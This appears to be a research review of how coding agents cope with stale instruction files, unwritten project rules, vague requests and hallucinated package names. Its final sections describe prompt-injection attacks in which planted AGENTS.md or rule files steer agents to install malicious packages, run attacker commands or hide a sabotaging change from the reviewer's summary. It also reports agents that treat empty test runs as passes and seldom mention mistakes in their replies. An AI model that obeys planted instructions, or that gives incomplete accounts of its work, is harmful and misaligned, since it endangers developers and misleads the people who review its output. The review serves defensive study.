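Agents used a stale line in the instruction file when the task led them to it. Every fix ends with running the tests, so nearly every agent ran the stale test command. None of the bugs in cog required the file that had moved, and no agent went looking for it. In aghub, agents looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the problem. They still did so in 16 of 40 runs when the report named the faulty function and the module it was now in, and 12 of those 16 runs were Sonnet's.

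The stale test command's failure was easy to overlook. The test program couldn't find the folder, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had piped its output through `tail` or `head` to shorten it. By default, the shell reports only whether the last program in a pipeline succeeded, and `tail` and `head` did. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't mark any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

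Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 went on to find the right place, typically within two more calls. As a result, the stale lines had almost no effect on whether the agents fixed the bugs. With the test command, 79 of 80 runs succeeded whether the line was stale, corrected or missing. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much for them to detect a difference in effort.

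No agent repaired the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and none suggested that the user should. Agents used an old path in 133 runs and mentioned the mistake in the final reply in only 21 of them. Leaving the file alone is reasonable when the request is to fix a bug. But the next session starts with the same wrong line, and a developer who sees a correct fix and passing tests has no reason to look for it.

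These figures aren't general rates, because they come from three instruction-file lines, two models from one company, and mostly small bugs. Agents probably encounter a stale test command more often than nearly any other stale line, because almost every task ends with running tests.

### Correcting the line in the order service

An agent that adds the check for negative totals would probably run the tests in the old folder first. If the folder is gone, the agent would most likely notice that nothing ran, search for the tests, run them in their new location and finish the task. The developer would lose a few seconds. But the agent might instead accept the empty run as a pass. In 2 of the 78 runs that used pyflow's stale command, the agent never went on to run tests anywhere else.

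It would be worse if the team had left a few old tests behind, because the command would run them and they could pass without executing the new code. An agent would then have far less reason to suspect a problem. Mehtiyev and colleagues didn't measure this case because they chose only paths that no longer existed.

The added sentence might not help here, because it concerns conventions and Xu and Wu tested it only on those. An agent could read it as also covering the location of the tests, but the agent can already see from the repository that the folder no longer exists.

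Deleting the outdated line is the quickest fix, and Anthropic's help pages recommend it because "outdated instructions are worse than none". Mohammadi and colleagues' results support that advice for conventions, since agents chose the better form a third of the time without a standard and never with a bad one. Deleting a stale test command helps less. Sonnet needed 7.8 calls with the stale command and the same number with no command, because without one it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even after the researchers removed every mention of it. In both studies, correcting the line worked better than deleting it.

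Finding a wrong path is easier than finding a wrong convention, because a script can check whether each path in the instruction file exists. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses do this when they load the file, and that agents treat a test run with no tests as a failure. They also suggest using a shell setting that makes a chain of programs fail if any one of them does, and having agents propose a correction whenever they work around a missing path. They didn't test any of these measures. In the order service, the path check would flag the old test folder at the start of the next session, before the agent had run anything.

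## Project rules that agents do not find or follow

An agent can also break a rule that is correct and up to date, either because it never reads the rule or because it reads it and doesn't apply it. Which of these happens depends a lot on where the project keeps the rule. Suppose the team behind the order service has these three:

| Rule | Where it is | How an agent could learn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
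| Run the linter before committing | `AGENTS.md` | The harness loads the file |
| Add a changelog entry for every change to a stage | `CONTRIBUTING.md`, a guide for human contributors | By opening the file |
| A stage must mark a bad order as rejected and never raise an exception, because an exception stops all the orders behind it | Nowhere, but one reviewer remembers the outage that led to it | By working it out from the other stages, or from the reviewer |

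*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how agents repair rule violations, notes that a project's architectural rules are often documented only in contributor guides or not documented, so the agent has to infer them from the code. The follow-up experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues showed that agents don't do this reliably.

### Why the tests still pass

Breaking many project rules doesn't cause any test to fail. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug in Django and passed the full test suite. Its patch included a new test containing `assertTrue(all(...))`, but Django's contributor documentation requires `assertIs` for checking true-or-false values. `assertTrue` accepts anything Python treats as true, such as the number 1, while `assertIs(x, True)` accepts only `True` itself. In this test the two would behave identically,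 because `all` returns only `True` or `False`. Running the code therefore can't reveal the violation, although a Django reviewer could spot it immediately.

Breaking the order service's rule about exceptions does change behavior, but the tests could still miss it. A test that submits one order with a negative total and expects an error would pass. Only a test with several orders would show that the rest never went through, and a team that hasn't written down the rule probably hasn't written that test either.

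### How often agents look for the rules

Dang and colleagues built the SWE-CC benchmark to measure how well agents follow the written rules of 12 open-source Python projects. A language model split each project's contributor documentation into individual rules, and the researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and automatically checkable. For each rule, the model wrote a short program that checks whether the rule applied to a piece of work and whether the agent followed it. These programs examine the agent's commands as well as its final patch.

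The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, but the agent also had to write commits and a pull request, which is a request for a project's maintainers to accept a change. Averaged over four models and two harnesses, agents resolved 83% of the issues and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. In runs that resolved the issue, they broke an average of 7.7 rules. About half of the violations in those runs involved how the agent worked, such as not running the test suite before committing, so a reviewer who saw only the patch couldn't have found them.

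The prompt gave the agents the address of the documentation and told them to consult it before starting. They tried to read it in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6%. More than half of the attempts failed, because the harness cut off the output or the agent mishandled the response. The four models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 76% of its runs with the OpenHands harness, while Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4% with either harness. None of the four is among the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the averages may not apply to stronger models.

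Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, looked at what agents do when nobody is testing them. They extracted 94,813 events, such as opening a file or running a command, from 557 real coding sessions. Only 3.2% of the events involved documentation, and 43% of the sessions had no such event at all. The documents were mostly ones that exist because of agents:

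| Type of document | Share of documentation events |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` | 35.4% |
| Agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs | 25.1% |
| Traditional technical documentation | 10.6% |
| API references, which describe how to call a library's functions | 1.3% |

The figures cover writing as well as reading, since the agent was creating or editing a document in 46% of the events. They leave out instruction files that the harness loads automatically, unless the agent later opens them, so agents see those files more often than the table shows. They also leave out websites, comments inside source files and what the model learned in training. An agent that never opens an API reference may still know the API well, but it is much less likely to know a small project's changelog rule without reading it.

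Gao and Chen found that agents usually consulted documentation on their own initiative, with only 7.5% of consultations following a problem. Breaking a convention rarely causes a problem during the session, so it rarely prompts the agent to look the convention up. They also found no case in which an agent explicitly checked its code against a document.

### Rules that agents read and still break

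To distinguish failures to find rules from failures to apply them, Dang and colleagues repeated all the runs with the rules collected in one local file that agents were told to read. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and nearly all of its text reached the context window. Average compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points, so the share of rules broken fell from 43.1% to about 34%, a reduction of only about a fifth.

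The effect varied by type of rule. These are the shares of applicable rules that agents followed in OpenHands, averaged over the four models:

| Type of rule | Agent has to find the rules | Rules in one file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| General code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
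| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |

When agents break commit rules, it seems to be mostly because they haven't found them. Django requires the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a period, while most projects do the opposite. Django also requires an issue number, which Flask forbids. An agent can't guess these rules, but it can easily follow them once it knows them. The style rules mostly match common practice, so the models followed them without looking them up.

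The figures for rules about AI use make agents look worse than they are, because some of these rules require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone can't truthfully do. Others simply require contributors to disclose which AI tools they used, and agents often omitted that disclosure even when the rule was in their context.

The checking programs are also imperfect. Two reviewers accepted 87% of the 150 they examined, and 529 of the 823 programs only approximate their rule, for example by looking for past-tense verbs in a list. On the 294 rules with an exact check, the file raised compliance by an average of 12.7 points, so finding the rules may matter somewhat more than the headline result suggests. Some projects also have more than 100 rules, and only a fraction of them apply to any one task. A shorter, better-chosen list might have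 worked better, but the study didn't test one.

Following a rule can also make the rest of the work worse. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the same web service from an empty folder under increasingly strict structural requirements. At first, the prompt specified only the web framework. Later versions also required:

- a division of the code into four layers, with rules about which layer may depend on which
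- a particular database
- a particular library for accessing the database

The prompt included all these requirements, so the agents didn't have to search for them. The same 291 checks tested the service's behavior every time. Among the model and harness combinations that did reasonably well without the extra requirements, the average share of checks passed fell by 30 percentage points when all the requirements applied. GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2% to 48.0%.

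Part of this drop is probably due to harder tasks rather than to the rules as such. A service that has to store its data in PostgreSQL is harder to write than one that can store it in any way that works, and faults in database code were the leading cause of failure. The harness also mattered, since MiniMax-M2.5 lost 30 points with mini-SWE-agent but 17 with OpenHands. Still, adding a correct structural rule to the prompt may make an agent more likely to fail.

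### Rules that exist only in code review

Maintainers often state a rule for the first time when they reject a change that breaks it. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a contributor to Pydantic, a Python data-validation library, added a feature by changing the format of a public data structure. The feature worked, but a reviewer pointed out that the change would break other people's code and suggested adding an optional parameter instead.

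He and colleagues used review comments like this one to build 303 tasks. For each task, a language model took the principle behind a comment, found a place in a different project where the principle would also make sense, and introduced a bug there. One set of tests checks whether the agent fixes the bug, and another checks whether the fix follows the principle. They kept a task only if they had one fix that passed both sets and another that passed only the first. Each model attempted every task once without being given the principle and once with it.

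| Model | Working fixes that followed the rule: without it / with it | All tasks with a working fix that followed the rule: without it / with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.6% / 70.5% | 41.3% / 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.2% / 64.4% | 38.0% / 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.7% / 64.2% | 36.3% / 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.8% / 46.4% | 3.3% / 4.3% |

About half of all working fixes broke the project's rule when the prompt left it out, and 221 of 644 (34%) still broke it when the prompt included it. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where an obvious fix breaks a rule, so these rates will be higher than in everyday work.

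For the weaker models, the middle column makes supplying the rule look more useful than it was. With the rule, GPT-5.4-mini produced about 40 fewer working fixes that broke the rule, but only 10 more that followed it, because it fixed about 30 fewer bugs overall. GPT-5.5 fixed almost as many bugs as before and followed the rule more often.

All four models were relatively poor at fixing more than the reported case. A bug report might mention one type of input when the same fault affects several, and a reviewer would expect the fix to cover them all. GPT-5.5 met this kind of requirement in 63% of its working fixes, compared with 82% for rules about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one.

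In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the review comments in their original projects. They linked 495 real issues to 1,787 design rules from past reviews and had three language models vote on whether each patch followed the rules that applied to it. Human experts agreed with about 81% of the verdicts they checked. Depending on the agent, only 33% to 50% of patches had at least one applicable rule and broke none.

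Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following these rules. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53% of the patches that passed the tests met the design standard, compared with 48% of those that failed. When the researchers gave the agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their patches, the share of Claude's patches that broke a rule fell from 37% to 31%, and no agent's share fell below 30%.

One of their examples shows how much information from a review discussion can be missing from the code. A bug in Django produced duplicate results from a database. A developer added a call to `distinct()` to fix it, and the maintainers accepted the patch because it passed the tests. They later reverted it after finding that it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for almost ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one based on `Exists()`. An agent running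 Gemini 3 Pro attempted the same issue, also used `distinct()`, and passed every test in the benchmark.

An agent asked to check its own work for unwritten rules may make unnecessary edits. *Fixed or Deleted?* found that agents working alone usually edited a change they were asked to review, even when it contained no defect.

### What maintainers would merge

The most direct way to test whether agents follow unwritten rules is to show their patches to the people who enforce those rules. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of those. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. Even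 after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some of these patches for poor style or ignoring the project's standards, but others because they broke other code or didn't really fix the issue. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to a reviewer's comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so some unwritten rules must vary between reviewers or change over time, and no agent could satisfy all of them.

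Newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had open-source maintainers turn their review criteria into a benchmark called FrontierCode. A patch that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero, and other patches earn a score for quality. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Ordinary bugs also lower these scores, so they don't measure only how well models follow unwritten rules, but Cognition lists failure to "respect unstated constraints" among the main weaknesses of current models.

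*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes one such constraint. The task was to create a `LOG_WARNING` function in a C++ project and use it for every warning. The prompt included the project's guidelines on testing and style, but they didn't cover multi-line warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The maintainer's criteria required the whole message to go through the new function. Both versions print the same text today, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, Claude's version will split each of these warnings between two places.

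## What agents assume when the request or the code leaves something open

The developer who typed "reject orders with a negative total" knew what "reject" meant, but the agent has to choose between raising an error, skipping the order, and marking it as rejected. Only marking it as rejected follows the team's unwritten rule about exceptions. The agent can ask, look at how the other stages treat bad orders, or guess by doing whatever was most common in its training data. Guessing takes the least effort, and nothing in the agent loop prevents it.

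The same thing happens when a model writes a library function, a version number or a package name from memory.

### What requests leave out

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first request omitted something that turned out to be necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later by looking at the project, but it could probably have learned the rest only by asking.

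Benchmark success rates tend to hide this problem because the tasks are described more clearly than many users' requests. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions of their 138 tasks because many of the original issues were too vague to test. SWE-bench Verified excludes issues that reviewers considered underspecified.

### What asking gains

Researchers measure how much asking questions helps an agent by removing information from a task and giving that information to a simulated user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agents attempted the short version alone, the short version with a simulated user who could answer questions, and the full issue. When Claude Sonnet 4 could ask questions about the short version, it solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text. The percentage was lower for older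 models, down to 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These gains came from a prompt that required the agent to ask questions. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the shortened issues. Telling it that questions were critical to success reduced this to 18%, and it rarely asked about issues that were already complete. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the prompts that made asking optional.

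*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with newer models. Its 100 tasks were based on paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Agents could question a simulated client only before they started building. The table shows the share of tasks that passed every acceptance test.

| Model | No questions | Questions | All requirements supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
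| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna, calculated as (49 − 6) / (75 − 6). GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested with questions, at 67%.

The scores without questions are probably lower than they would be for a typical change to existing code, because these tasks involved new software and the tests required particular inputs and outputs that the request might not mention. In the order service, an agent could learn many of these details from the surrounding files.

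### How often agents ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each task, including missing values, ambiguous wording and contradictory requirements, and left agents to decide whether to ask about them. These results are for the 150 software tasks and count a task as solved if any of an agent's three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
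| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |

The fall in the success rate is dramatic partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would cover all of them in only

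0.35⁴ ≈ 0.015

or 1.5% of attempts. The last column is a better guide to behavior, and it still shows that these models asked about little more than a third of the gaps at best.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that addressed a real gap and penalizing irrelevant ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks.

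Asking more often doesn't guarantee a better result. In *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents worked with simulated users over long sessions. Claude Opus 5 asked for input on 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, but they passed almost the same share of the tests for new functionality, 52.2% and 51.5%.

Who the user was made a much bigger difference. Averaged over 13 models, agents passed 78.5% of these tests when the simulated user was a software architect and 23.0% when the user couldn't code, on the same underlying tasks. An architect can describe the change precisely and notice when the agent has misunderstood, while a non-coder may only be able to describe what looks wrong. Real users vary more than these simulated ones, but the size of the gap suggests that an agent's assumptions matter most when the user has trouble spotting them.

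### Which questions to ask, and when

A useful question has an answer that would change the program. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, test for this by running code:

1. A model lists possible questions and removes any that are irrelevant or already answered by the request.
2. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and generates three programs for each answer.
3. All six programs run on the same inputs.
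4. The question qualifies if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree with each other and the two groups produce different results.

For the order service, one group might raise an error and the other might mark the order as rejected. The two would handle an order with a total of −5 differently, so a question about what "reject" means would qualify, though one about the new function's name probably wouldn't.

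When GPT-5.5 chose its own questions, it asked 15% of those marked as important in the benchmark. With CONTRA, it asked 37%, and about half of all its questions were important. The benchmark consists of self-contained programming problems, so it doesn't test CONTRA on questions that another file in a repository could answer.

The value of a clarification also depends on when the agent gets it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that in long agent tasks, a clarification of the goal lost nearly all its value after the agent had completed 10% of the work. A clarification of the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After that point, asking for any clarification left the agent worse off than never asking.

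An agent often can't ask everything at the start, because it has to look around before it can identify some gaps. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could see only the task description. This is consistent with the previous result if the agent reads first and asks before it edits. The Claude Sonnet models in Ambig-SWE worked this way, and they got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

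### Evidence that agents see but don't use

In the order service, a careful agent might not need to ask about "reject", because the other stages show how to handle a bad order. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents find and use evidence like this. In one of their examples, payments in an online shop often time out, and the user wants the agent to write code that retries them. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

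The benchmark has 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project, and the user's request covers at most two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64.1% of the tasks when the request included every requirement and 10.9% when it didn't. The other seven strong models also scored more than 50 percentage points lower on their first submission when the request left requirements out. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 29.7% when it could resubmit up to three times after being told about a consequence, such as a double charge.

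In those figures, a task counted as solved only if the agent met all five requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol met 88.8% of the individual requirements with the full request and 48.8% with the partial one.

In a study of 100 failures, 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran the program and the output showed the problem, but it didn't fix it. Only 5 failures came mainly from never running the decisive check. So agents often looked at the evidence but kept their first interpretation despite what they found.

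A prompt that told agents to treat the request as evidence rather than a complete specification raised the share of requirements they met on the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points. A separate planning phase didn't increase the number of tasks solved by any of the three models tested. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

### Whether confidence is a useful warning

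Evidence is mixed on whether current agents can tell when they are guessing, which would let them know when to ask. In 45% of one class of its failures in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing.

Deng and colleagues used a language model to identify turns in which an agent became more confident in a wrong direction, for example by inventing a technical reason to dismiss a correct hint. Such turns ranged from 5.6% of the total for Claude Opus 5 to 23.3% for Qwen3.5-122B, and stronger models had a smaller share of them.

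*Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a multi-agent system as having well-calibrated uncertainty because it asks fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of calibration than showing that an agent is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the same approach only raised the share of important questions that GPT-5.5 asked from 15% to 20%.

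Asking an agent "how sure are you?" combines its confidence about the code with its confidence about what the user wants. An agent can be certain that a line of code will raise an exception without knowing whether the user wants one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. If the first rating reaches a threshold, the agent has to ask the user for clarification.

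An agent's explanation of what it thinks the user wants may be more informative than a number. After the questions in SWE-Clar, a separate copy of each agent explained the requirements, and a judge compared its answers with the correct ones. Depending on the model, the code passed the relevant tests 86–91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 34–68% of the time when it was wrong. If the agent states an assumption before it starts, such as "bad orders will raise an error", the developer can correct it in one sentence.

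Correcting a wrong assumption later may take much more work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten agents, including one running Claude Opus 5.5, on series of requests without anyone checking the results. All ten made mistakes that went unnoticed, some within the first five requests, and they failed far more often when they had to build on unchecked work.

### Library versions and interfaces

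A model learns a library from code and documentation written over many years, so its memory mixes versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes an older test in which GPT-4o had to solve 116 Python problems using a specified version of a library. Even with ten attempts at each, it solved 39.9%.

Outdated code often still runs, which makes the mistake harder to detect. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) used tasks with both a current function and a deprecated one, which the library still supports but advises against using. The approach that did best with current functions solved 80.5% of the tasks when either function counted, as it would in ordinary tests, and 50.0% when only the current one did.

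An agent can do better than a model working from memory because it can look up the answer, but whether it does seems to depend on the tools. *YUL* (2026) recorded which versions two coding agents chose when they added dependencies, the outside packages a project uses. For Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust, the agents mostly used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which find a current version automatically, and few of the versions they chose were out of date.

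For GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automatic checks, the agents typed the version themselves without looking up the latest one. All 30 runs of each agent used an old version, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. These aren't all errors, because *YUL* counts anything behind the latest release as stale, and an old version may still work well. But the contrast suggests that using a tool with a built-in lookup is more reliable than relying on an agent to check.

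Agents can also go wrong by assuming that a project uses the latest version of a library. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent repairing a project that was restricted to old versions of Django. The agent assumed that a newer Django setting applied and searched for information about it without first checking which version was installed. Its fix then used the wrong form for one of the old version's functions. Checking the project's configuration and installed packages would have corrected the assumption, but the agent based its search on it instead.

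### Memory of public repositories

A model may also have memorized the repository itself. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use popular open-source projects whose issues, fixes and discussions are public. A model trained on them could find the right file without working out where the fault is.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam tested whether models rely on memory by giving them only the text of an issue and asking which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on repositories outside the benchmark. Some of the 53% may also come from memory, since those repositories were public too, or from guesses based on common naming habits. The 23-point gap is harder to explain without memory, although the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

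*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a more gradual test. Human experts divide each issue into pieces, from broad to specific, and the model receives one piece at a time without seeing any files. The researchers record whether it recalls nothing useful, the affected files or names, the logic of the fix, or the actual patch and tests. A model could sensibly infer the right file from a detailed description, but almost certainly not the patch from a vague one.

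*Code-QA-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about code rather than on fixes. It removes the documentation, which a model is especially likely to have memorized, and compares the model's answers under three conditions to separate what it memorized from what it learned by reading the code.

A model's own knowledge can hide a missing requirement, just as it can hide a missing file. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave Qwen 3 Coder the shortened issues without letting it ask questions, it sometimes filled in the missing details from what it already knew, and it guessed correctly often enough that this may have inflated its score.

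None of this helps with private code that the model has never seen, so scores on famous repositories are likely to overstate how well an agent will navigate a company's own project. What the model learned from other projects may still help, but it can also mislead. In most projects, code in a folder called `legacy` probably matters less than code in `stages`. An agent that assumes this about the order service will edit the wrong amount check, and it has no memory of this project to correct the assumption.

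### Package names that don't exist

Models sometimes write the name of a package that has never existed, which is called package hallucination. The name usually sounds right. If nobody has registered it, the install command fails and the mistake does little harm. But public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) let anyone with an email address upload a package, and they don't review first-time uploads. An attacker can find a name that models tend to invent, then register it. The next person or agent to install that package gets the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

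The best-known measurements come from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), which tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by language models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. This consistency makes the attack practical, because a name that appeared only once would be useless to an attacker.

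Newer models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models from 2026 and found 104 names that all five invented. If a registry accepted a package under one of those names, that package could reach users of several companies' models.

In at least one well-documented case, people installed a package that models had invented. In late 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. No such package existed; the real tool comes with a package of a different name. Lanyado registered an empty, harmless package under the invented name. People downloaded it thousands of times within about three months, and one of Alibaba's public repositories included it in its installation instructions.

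These rates describe models that write code in a single response, so they don't directly apply to agents. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package sees the command fail and can look for the right one. *YUL* found that agents often use install commands, which is encouraging. But if an attacker has registered the name, the command succeeds, which seems to confirm that the package is the right one. The code may then run before a person reads the name.

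Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. The agent would also have to check things like who published it, how old it is and whether it links to a credible project. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a program that automates some of this. It extracts package names from generated code, examines the registry's information about each one, and makes the model try again if a name looks invented. If several attempts fail, a different model takes over. *PackMonitor* (2026) intervenes earlier, monitoring package names as the model generates them.

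*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who can change an agent's instruction file can use it to steer the agent to a package of the attacker's choice, without waiting for a model to invent a package name.

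## Attacks that plant instructions or false descriptions in what the agent reads

The outdated line in the order service's `AGENTS.md` got there by accident, but somebody could also write a wrong line on purpose, and the agent would receive it in the same way. Coding agents generally treat the text that comes with a project as if the project's owner had written it. This assumption is useful because the owner usually did write the text, or at least approved it. But a project also contains libraries written by strangers, bug reports from the public and files that a developer copied from a website, and an attacker may need to control only one of these.

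### Who can write what the agent reads

| Text | Who can usually write it | How it reaches the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction files | The project's developers, the author of any shared file they copied, and any program that can write to the folder | User message, marked as instructions |
| READMEs, comments and file names | The project's developers and the authors of any outside code it includes | Usually tool output |
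| Issues and work items | On a public project, anyone with an account | Tool output, or part of the task description |
| Error reports | Anyone who can cause or fake an error | Tool output from a connected service |

The channels that outsiders can reach most easily have the least authority. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of 78 studies, divides attackers into three levels. Attackers at the lowest level can post issues, code comments and web pages but have no access to private repositories. An instruction file is harder to change, but a line that an attacker adds to one has the same authority as the developer's request.

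### Instruction files that the owner didn't write

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that an `AGENTS.md` file had been planted in a customer's Downloads folder. The customer had started a coding agent there, so the harness loaded the file as though Downloads were a project. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but a step near the end presented a malicious package as part of the setup. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

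Nobody knows how the AGENTS.md file got into the customer's Downloads folder. Forever showed that a web page can save one there, and KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that the user doesn't have to click anything. About half of Forever's customers start coding agents in Downloads. In the company's own tests, Codex ran the planted command more than 90% of the time. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the file on the customer's machine was a real attack.

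A library can also write the file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrated this with a compromised library that created an `AGENTS.md` whenever it detected Codex. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of the summary for reviewers. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk wasn't significantly greater than that of any compromised library. That's reasonable, since such a library can already run its own code, but here the harmful change also appears in the project as the agent's work, with a summary that omits it.

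A person watching the session might notice something odd, but Codex can also run unattended. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) found that in this mode Codex carried out planted instructions before starting on the user's request.

### How often poisoned rule files worked in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often attacks like these succeed. Its test system, AIShellJack, contained 314 planted instructions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Each instruction used neutral language to describe something an attacker might want done on a Linux computer, such as searching for stored passwords.

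The researchers took five rule files (instruction files for code editors) from a popular online collection and paired each with a public codebase of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. In each test, they planted one instruction in the rule file, asked the editor to refactor the code (reorganize it without changing what it does) according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran. Both editors had permission to run commands without asking. The table gives the results for a TypeScript project.

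| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the study gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was much safer in Copilot than in Cursor, so safety depends on the harness as well as the model. On the other four codebases, which the researchers tested only with Cursor's automatic setting, the rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%.

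An attack counted as successful if the editor ran a command that even partly matched the planted instruction. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had gone through completely.

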